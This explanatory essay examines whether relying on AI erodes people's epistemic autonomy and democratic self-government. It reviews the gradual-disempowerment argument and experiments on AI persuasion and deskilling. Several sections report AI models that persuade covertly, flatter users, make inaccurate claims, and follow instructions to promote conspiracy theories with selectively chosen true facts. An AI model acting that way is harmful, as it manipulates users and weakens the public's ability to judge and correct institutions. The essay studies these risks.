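# Will reliance on AI erode people's ability to think and govern for themselves?

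## What epistemic autonomy is, and why AI might weaken or strengthen it

Epistemic autonomy is the ability to form and revise one's beliefs by one's own judgement. The idea is old in philosophy (Kant told his readers to use their own reason), but it has become a practical matter now that people put questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these systems for facts, for health advice, and for opinions on which party has the better tax plan. Some researchers fear that relying on them will leave citizens easier to steer, less able to reason without help, and eventually unable to correct their own institutions. Others expect AI to clear up false beliefs and bring far more people into public debate.

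The dispute also concerns a society's capacity for self-government, which is citizens' collective ability to form political views, notice when institutions fail them, and contest or replace those in power. A society can keep this capacity even if many of its members know little about politics, and could in principle lose it even if everyone still reasoned well individually. An argument that chatbots will cause democracy to decline therefore has to show more than that they weaken individual reasoning.

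### Thinking for oneself with other people's help

Even an autonomous thinker has to rely on other people's knowledge. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that anyone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with crude, untested and therefore irrational beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also start from the fact that nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other people who know more.

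Hardwig took this as an objection to autonomy, but Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, takes it as an objection only to that picture of autonomy. Matheson describes a Maverick, who refuses to take anyone's word for anything and so knows very little, and a Codependent, who defers to others on almost every question, including whom to defer to. Between them is the autonomous person, who manages their own inquiries by deciding what to look into, when to think something through and when to ask. Matheson focuses on inquiry because people can control how they inquire but cannot simply will themselves to believe something. Matheson also distinguishes this virtue from the right of the same name, which is the right to inquire without interference and which a censor violates. Someone who has an uncensored chatbot but no inclination to question it has the right but lacks the virtue.

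In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) proposes replacing the term "intellectual autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence". Levy observes that philosophers begin nearly every account of intellectual autonomy by explaining that it is not what it sounds like, and that the ideal lends respectability to people on social media who urge others to "do your own research". The disagreement is largely about terminology, since Levy and Matheson agree that good thinkers rely on others without being servile. But it matters for measuring how AI affects people. A study that counted every question put to a chatbot as a loss of autonomy would be measuring the wrong thing, because trusting others for good reasons is part of epistemic autonomy.

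Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (Bracker and van Woudenberg, 2026) lists four features that a person can have more or less of: working things out, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs in ways that do not bypass one's own competence, and believing conscientiously. For example, a nine-year-old who accepts corrections from Grammarly, a program that corrects people's writing, exercises very little autonomy. A professional editor who uses it keeps nearly all of hers, because she can tell a good correction from a bad one. The paper also describes "autonomy self-deception", in which a user grows dependent while still feeling competent. If that is common, asking people whether AI has made them worse thinkers will tell us little.

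If a better-informed AI adviser is always at hand, it is unclear why people should still think things through. Matheson shows in *Why Think for Yourself?* that this puzzle arises even without AI, because somebody else is better placed to answer nearly every question. One of Matheson's answers, as Levy reports it, is that a person who has reasoned through a question can judge how new contrary evidence affects the conclusion, but someone who accepted the conclusion from a reliable source can't know whether the source had already considered that evidence. This is a serious advantage in politics, where contrary evidence arrives every week.

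*Belief offloading* means leaving the formation of a belief to an AI system. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates an assisted form, in which the system supplies reasons and comparisons that the user works through, from an automated form, in which the user does little of that work. People can use the same chatbot in either way, which suggests looking for damage to epistemic autonomy in how they use it.

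### What self-government asks of citizens

Voters delegate lawmaking to representatives, and few people regard this as a surrender. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) argues that the arrangement is acceptable because citizens can still understand, criticise, organise around and replace their representatives, with the help of journalism, opposition parties, courts and associations. Without those abilities, a country would be a democracy only in name, even if its laws were good.

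Yao applies the comparison to an imaginary AI that carries out every task without error but has no authority to decide what the tasks are for. This is useful because many complaints about AI, such as that it makes things up or is biased, lose force as the systems improve. Even with a flawless system, Yao argues, people would need to set goals, give and ask for reasons, contest decisions, refuse or rebuild an arrangement that harms them, and take part in the shared practices where they learn to do all this. Yao calls the loss of these capacities "capacity dissolution". It differs from ordinary deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars or use logarithm tables, and this has not harmed their citizenship. Their citizenship does suffer when a public agency sends out correct decisions but nobody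 the applicant can reach is able to explain the rule, and checking those decisions for errors would not reveal the problem.

Yao's analysis is conceptual and includes no measurements. How much it should worry us depends partly on what democracy is. On a minimalist view, voters need only be able to throw out a government whose results they dislike. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, therefore finds the political danger of language models clearest under theories in which democracy requires more than this. Still, even on the minimalist view, voters have to recognise a bad result and identify who is responsible. Anderson and Pro (2026), in *The autonomy paradox*, raise a more personal concern, that citizens who form opinions with a chatbot may lose the ability to tell which opinions are their own. Anderson and Pro expect the outcome to vary with the task and with how people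 use the tool.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

The most ambitious pessimistic argument starts with society as a whole rather than with individual minds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, even if no AI system rebels or seizes power.

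The argument starts from why large institutions serve people. They do so partly because people steer them through explicit acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions have also needed human labour and thought to function, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. That reason weakens when AI can do the work more cheaply. Competition then pushes organisations to replace people, because those that keep humans involved lose ground to rivals that do not. In the economy, this means that people lose first their wages and then their role in business decisions.

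AI could also weaken epistemic autonomy through culture, though this is less obvious. Stories, norms and ideologies have always needed people to carry them, which set a rough limit on how harmful they could become, because a way of life that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems can now write the stories, select who sees them, and keep people company. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9% of newly published US news articles. As the machine-made share grows, the survival of culture depends less on whether it meets human needs, and material that exploits human weaknesses can spread further than it used to. This is worrying for self-government because people also get from culture the ideas they would use to object. Citizens who learned what a good society looks like from systems built to hold their attention might not see what they had lost.

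States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and each of these roles gives citizens some leverage even between elections. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that taxes AI companies and uses AI to run its offices and police its streets needs people's cooperation less, though it might well still hold elections. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an efficient administration that citizens can no longer influence, with an automated security apparatus strong enough to contain a revolt. These losses of leverage also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion.

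People could lose their leverage this way even if they reasoned as well as ever. But good reasoning could help them stop the process, which becomes irreversible only if they fail to notice it, or fail to organise, while they still have leverage.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that they would fail, arguing that such scenarios under-specify the social mechanisms. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have resisted. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck for rules on the use of AI in 2023. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often fight to get it back. Countries also respond differently from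 one another, as the AI laws of the European Union, China and the United States already show.

*Gradual Disempowerment* can answer some of this criticism. It would be unfair to say the paper has no mechanism, because it describes how competition combines with the spread of economic power into politics. It also has a decent reply on resistance. Jedlička grants that the loom-breakers achieved little that lasted. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop being needed. The paper is weaker on differences between countries. A global and permanent loss requires every major power to go the same way, and rivalry between states might push them all along, but someone would have to show that it does. Jedlička concedes in turn that events could follow the gradual course the paper describes for a long time before unrest broke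 out. The two sides are therefore closer than they look, though they disagree about whether people will react in time.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes a different criticism. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that reliably serves human interests could be a great improvement. It adds that societies could deal with problems as they emerge. Both arguments have force, but they assume the public can tell whether AI is serving it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions that assumption by asking whether people's judgement might decline before large-scale delegation begins, and so affect how much they delegate. Institutions might also lose touch with the public. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) points out that AI changes how much effort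 it takes to take part in politics. If a letter to a ministry takes no effort to produce, receiving many letters no longer shows what the public thinks.

### Three ways AI could weaken judgement

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) names three mechanisms through which AI could weaken the public's judgement: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops.

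*Persuasion* means changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* means changing it by deception or other means that bypass the person's judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) counts exploiting cognitive biases as manipulation for this reason. Real cases are harder to classify. If a chatbot offers twenty facts and three are invented, it still looks to the reader as if it is giving reasons. *Microtargeting*, fitting a political message to the recipient's traits, can serve honest argument or exploit a weakness. *Sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can reinforce a mistake even when nobody set out to spread it.

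*Cognitive offloading* is handing a mental task to a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list. It does harm when it leads to deskilling in something the person still needs. Detecting this requires a test of *unaided performance*, meaning how well the person does the task after the AI is taken away, because someone can produce good work with the AI whether or not they have kept the skill.

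Developers train models on human writing, people write with the models' help, and developers then train later models on the results. Yang and colleagues argue that these feedback loops already make ideas more alike and might later fragment the public. The loss of variety is a danger for self-government because people can vote only for alternatives that someone has thought of.

The mechanisms can also reinforce one another, since a person who has stopped checking claims is easier to mislead. But Yang and colleagues do not think decline is inevitable. They say AI could be an "unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though this will not happen by default.

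### The case that AI strengthens judgement

Optimists compare citizens who use AI with citizens as they actually are, who are short of time and rely on party labels and rumours, and most of whom never read legislation. A chatbot can explain a budget in plain words, in the reader's own language, as often as the reader asks. Marchal and colleagues expect that tutoring adapted to each learner will open specialised subjects to people who previously had no access to them. An AI system can also compare a politician's claim with the public record in a minute, a check that used to take an afternoon. If the system is accurate and shows its sources, its user has better grounds for trust than before, which is a gain in autonomy on Bracker and van Woudenberg's account.

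A larger hope is that AI could help many more citizens deliberate, meaning weigh reasons together before they decide. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite evidence that people who take part in organised deliberation learn facts, moderate their views and dislike their opponents less. But organised deliberation is hard to extend to large numbers, because a citizens' assembly typically seats only 50 to 200 people and needs trained facilitators, a venue and pay for those who attend. Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI to prompt participants to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic, condense thousands of contributions into a summary, and moderate for civility and equal chances to speak. Each extra participant would then require some computing time instead of a facilitator's hours. None of these tasks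 requires AI to reach a conclusion on anyone's behalf, and Enríquez and colleagues insist that it should not. They want it to make information easier to access while people still take the time to reconsider their own views.

They acknowledge that summaries tend to lose minority views, that models flatter users, and that users may prefer agreement to being challenged. They also recall that social media once promised to give everyone a voice, but platforms then pursued attention because it was profitable. The optimistic case is mainly about what AI could do if people built it for deliberation, and the pessimistic case is mainly about what commercial pressure will produce, so both could be correct.

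*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to the focus on deliberation. It argues that a healthy democracy depends on enduring publics, which are lasting bodies of citizens who shape how a society acts together. People in power have little reason to listen to an online assembly that disbands after a weekend, however well it deliberates.

### Writing, search engines and the charge of crying wolf

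People have worried about this kind of decline before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Search engines prompted similar fears about memory. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that every landmark in computing has revived both hopes and fears for democracy, and notes that Langdon Winner was already describing the "computer romantics" and their sceptics in 1984. Literate societies went on to govern themselves at least as well as illiterate ones, which is a reason to doubt new forecasts of mental decline.

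The usual reply is that AI takes over a different part of the work than earlier tools did. Writing stores a person's thoughts. A search engine returns a page of links, but the reader still has to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot can do both for the reader. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that people have always lost practice at tasks they offload, but notes that conversational AI extends offloading to evaluation, planning and long stretches of problem-solving. People would need to be good at evaluation to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

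That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on how well writing turned out, but it is not evidence of harm. A system that can evaluate for someone can also present both sides and let them judge, and many people never compared those links very carefully anyway. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* itself adds that nobody has yet established whether chatbots' human-like manner causes people to keep offloading more.

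### Four claims that evidence can test

The pessimistic argument is easier to examine in pieces, because the pieces call for different kinds of evidence.

1. **AI can move people's beliefs whether or not it tells the truth.** Experiments can compare people's views before and after a conversation and check the accuracy of what the AI told them. If only accurate arguments worked, persuasive AI would be mostly good news.
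2. **Relying on AI lowers unaided performance.** This calls for tests with the AI switched off, and for a comparison group that learned or practised without it.
3. **Both effects occur in ordinary use.** Participants in an experiment read what the researcher puts in front of them. At home they can ignore the chatbot, argue with it or ask it about dinner.
4. **Together these effects leave citizens unable to correct their institutions.** Here the evidence has to come from elections, courts, protests and public administration, over years.

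Evidence of shifted opinions and weaker skills, however strong, would not by itself establish a loss of self-government. Voters who write worse essays than their parents did may still recognise a corrupt minister, and a free press or a determined minority can notice many problems on everyone else's behalf. To show that citizens no longer correct their institutions, researchers would have to find institutional errors that citizens would once have caught, and trace the failure to catch them to citizens' use of AI.

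## Experiments on whether AI changes what people believe

In October 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks, and said it would handle it through other rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI now persuades extremely well in experiments, but that there is no evidence of it doing so outside them.

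Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which typically chats about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. Ratings shift a little regardless of the chat, so researchers count only the difference between the two groups as persuasion.

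### What makes an AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's views by about 9 points. They were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI, by 41% with one model and 52% with another.

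Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size with different post-training differed by 3.5 points. The team also built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would shift the participant most, and sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, the kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A group therefore doesn't need a large company's budget to have a persuasive AI.

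Microtargeting had very little effect on persuasion. Giving models information such as the participant's initial opinion, age and party increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Perhaps people reveal the useful information during the conversation anyway.

Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive. Across the experiments, the more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it was.

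Those claims also became less accurate. When researchers asked the newer GPT-4o for facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but in the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% were inaccurate.

The models do not seem to have persuaded people by lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of asking the models for so many claims. They are still a problem, because they apparently did not make the models less persuasive.

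Talking with AI can also shift people's views of candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* adds that about a third of the shift remained weeks later, and that bots were less than half as persuasive without facts and evidence. Accuracy was uneven here too, with bots arguing for right-leaning candidates making more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Scientific American.

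*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with campaign videos. It measured the share of people who supported a policy, which gives larger numbers than average movement along a scale. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition, AI conversations raised support by about 20 percentage points and a campaign video by 13.5. Instructing the models to use information made some slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

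### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers, who are tougher competition than a campaign video because they can reply. The researchers recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid each for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

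The team then invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After coaching, their results were about one point better, which could be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally, the AI replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

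This suggests that the AI's advantage came from quantity. Word for word, it argued about as well as a very good human debater, but it said far more. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell much more than their ratings of how well it understood them. The number of claims also predicted which groups of human persuaders did best. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects, and it doesn't explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

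The last possibility matters for epistemic autonomy, because nobody can check 37 claims in fifteen minutes. Participants in these experiments were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. Altman's word "superhuman" therefore fits only in a narrow sense. The AI argues about as well as a human but types faster than any human can, and a campaign would have no reason to slow it down.

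AI can also get people to act. In another study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity raised them by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well. But the fact-heavy conversations that work best on opinions are less effective at producing political action, so changing opinions and prompting action can be different skills.

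Most of the effect on opinions wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In a follow-up to the debating study five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody has yet established whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Whether truth has an advantage

The pessimists' first claim is that AI can change people's beliefs whether or not it tells the truth. This would be wrong if true conclusions were much easier to argue for than false ones.

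The most encouraging evidence came in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had GPT-4 argue against their reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs serve needs other than accuracy, and that brief exposure to counterevidence therefore couldn't durably change them.

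*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026) tested which parts of a conversation with an AI change people's beliefs. The full conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. No other change made a detectable difference, including warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate and halving the length of the replies. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so smaller ones may exist. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's beliefs had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. Most of the effect seems to come from facts, and the paper suggests that humans might persuade people as well as the AI if they had the same evidence to hand.

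But people respond to claims that look factual. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told the AI to argue either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
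|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, truth had no consistent advantage when the AI was free to lie. OpenAI's standard safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, but a simple instruction to use accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the debunking roughly as effective as before. The rise shrank partly because, in about 15% of conversations, the model given this instruction failed to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts.

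When the model did comply, it kept about 64% of its usual effect by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. This is manipulation with true statements, so a reader or fact-checker who checked each claim would find little wrong.

GPT-5.2, which Costello and colleagues also tested, mostly ignored instructions to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief in it fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions, but the other three recent models generally followed them despite their developers' ordinary safeguards. Whether a persuasive AI promotes true beliefs therefore depends heavily on who builds it and who writes its instructions.

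Some results suggested that truth has an advantage. With the first model, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. People also seemed more cautious about what they would say in public. Debunking made them much more willing to post against the theory, while promotion had little effect on what they would share. But the correction worked because the researchers gave it to everyone straight after the deception. Outside a laboratory, someone has to notice the deception first. The participants often didn't, and they rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the honest one's.

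Debunking is harder when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking by AI within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Conversations with the AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points, and a static list of the known facts lowered it less. In the Trump case, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution while so little was known. Evidence that people carried this caution over to later events was mixed.

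Corrections also depend on whether people trust the corrector. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the AI was biased against the participant's own party reduced the chatbot's effect on the misconception by 28%, and people argued back more. Such suspicion would protect people from a dishonest chatbot, but here it made them less responsive to a valid correction. Politicians who don't want to be fact-checked can encourage the same suspicion.

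### From the survey to everyday use

All these experiments used paid participants. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this in 2024 and 2025 by secretly posting AI-written comments, some under invented identities, in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The episode shows that AI comments can pass as human in a real forum and persuade some members to say they have changed their view, but it is weak evidence of how AI affects people who have not asked for an argument. The researchers never formally published their results after the forum's moderators protested.

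The best test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

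Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The smaller figure is hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a comparison between two of them would be roughly ±0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's initial views. Covert persuasion may have had no effect, or as much as three times the estimated effect, which would still be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

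Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. Some arithmetic helps to test this. Take a million users who oppose a policy. If covert persuasion shifts all of them by one point, about 10,000 come to support it. Open conversations win over 21 in every hundred, so about 47,600 of them, or 4.8% of the users, would produce the same result. (The effects in standard deviations give a break-even share of 9.4%, so the 4.8% is only a rough guide.)

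Kalla is therefore right that 21 points is not a forecast for the whole population. If one user in twenty has such a conversation, the population moves by about one point. Open persuasion fades, so a lasting effect requires a larger share of users. If two-fifths of the effect survived, as in the 2025 experiments after a month, about 12% of users would need to have such a conversation to match a covert effect that did not fade.

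Users may start political conversations without being forced into them. By the same calculation, if 20% did so on an issue that mattered, the immediate shift would exceed four points. These users may be easier to persuade than the average participant because they want an answer, or harder because they already care about the subject. The covert chatbot could also act only when its topic came up. If people rarely mention economic policy while asking for recipes and help with emails, the small effect partly reflects a lack of opportunities, and a subject that comes up more often might give a different result.

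*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The article cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost a campaign between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the arguments would suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, since the conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes and few people give a stranger's political message that long.

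Getting attention is hardest for a campaign that has to approach strangers, but a company already has the attention of people who consult its chatbot every day. The covert part of Kalla's experiment comes closest to testing how much such a company could influence people by slanting its answers. It found little effect, but it covered only one policy over eight weeks.

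## Experiments on whether AI weakens or supports people's own reasoning

Finding out whether AI weakens judgement requires testing how well people reason without its help. Experiments on persuasion can't settle the question, because people can keep all their opinions and still get worse at reasoning.

In one Turkish school, pupils with a chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than pupils without one, but then 17% lower in an exam they took without it. Their higher practice scores therefore did not show that they had learned more.

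People may rarely have to manage without AI, but they still have to judge whether it is reliable, and they can't settle that by asking it. Asking a second AI helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

### Solving problems after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get the solution to a problem just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving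 up.

The second experiment repeated this with a test beforehand, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the final problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
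| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI, which left a more able control group.

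The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in how often people skipped questions could easily be. So the evidence that people do worse after the AI is taken away is stronger than the evidence that they give up more often, although the reading experiment found both.

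A simple explanation for the results is that the controls had been practising while many of the AI users had been copying. Ten minutes is too short for people to have forgotten fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest two further causes. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments can't separate these causes from missed practice, or from annoyance at losing a useful tool. Controls in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but it only contained solutions they had already seen, so losing it may have annoyed them less.

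In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, much more than the controls, who had also worked unaided, so different kinds of people probably made different choices. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems and may have missed differences in ability or effort.

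### Hints instead of answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by deciding which kind of AI, if any, each pupil got. Their trial at the Turkish school covered nearly 1,000 pupils and produced the 48% and 17% figures. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher gave a lesson, and pupils practised and then took an exam without help. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a version that followed teachers' instructions to give hints rather than answers.

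The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its pupils then did about as well in the exam as those who had used textbooks, so it prevented the harm but didn't produce any extra learning. The hints may be only part of the reason, because the researchers also gave the tutor the correct solutions. The ordinary chatbot didn't have them and was right only 51% of the time.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, though. Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 had every solution, and people still did worse afterwards.

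AI help can teach people something. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received maths help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received no help. This was an easier comparison for AI than the one in the Turkish study, where the control group had a teacher and a textbook.

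Pupils misjudged their own progress. Those who used the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as the others, and those who used the tutor thought they had learned more. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. This fits Bracker and van Woudenberg's idea of autonomy self-deception.

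*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) found neither harm nor lasting benefit from using AI. Participants finished a game of Othello, in which players compete to cover a board with their own discs. The 111 people who could consult GPT-5.5 ended with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for the 100 people who could not. On two similar puzzles without AI, the GPT-5.5 group was only 0.25 discs ahead, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.6 behind to 1.1 ahead. People in that group still rated their unaided play as more successful than the other group rated theirs.

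People who explained their thinking to the AI tended to play better afterwards, and people who asked it for moves tended to play worse. One participant began by asking the AI "where?!", wrote "now?" four times, narrowly won, and then did poorly alone. Another, who called the AI unhelpful, asked it about general principles, lost badly with its help, and then tied for the best unaided score in the study.

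Li and colleagues picked these two as extreme cases, and the overall pattern is only a correlation. But if users dislike help that teaches them, a company that follows their ratings will tend to supply help that doesn't.

The Othello players may have avoided harm because they were more engaged than Liu and colleagues' participants. They had passed a test on writing instructions for an AI, they had to send it at least five messages, and the AI was set up to act as a coach.

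### Agreeable assistants

In politics, people usually ask about a hunch rather than a problem with a known correct answer, and a sycophantic AI may simply support the hunch.

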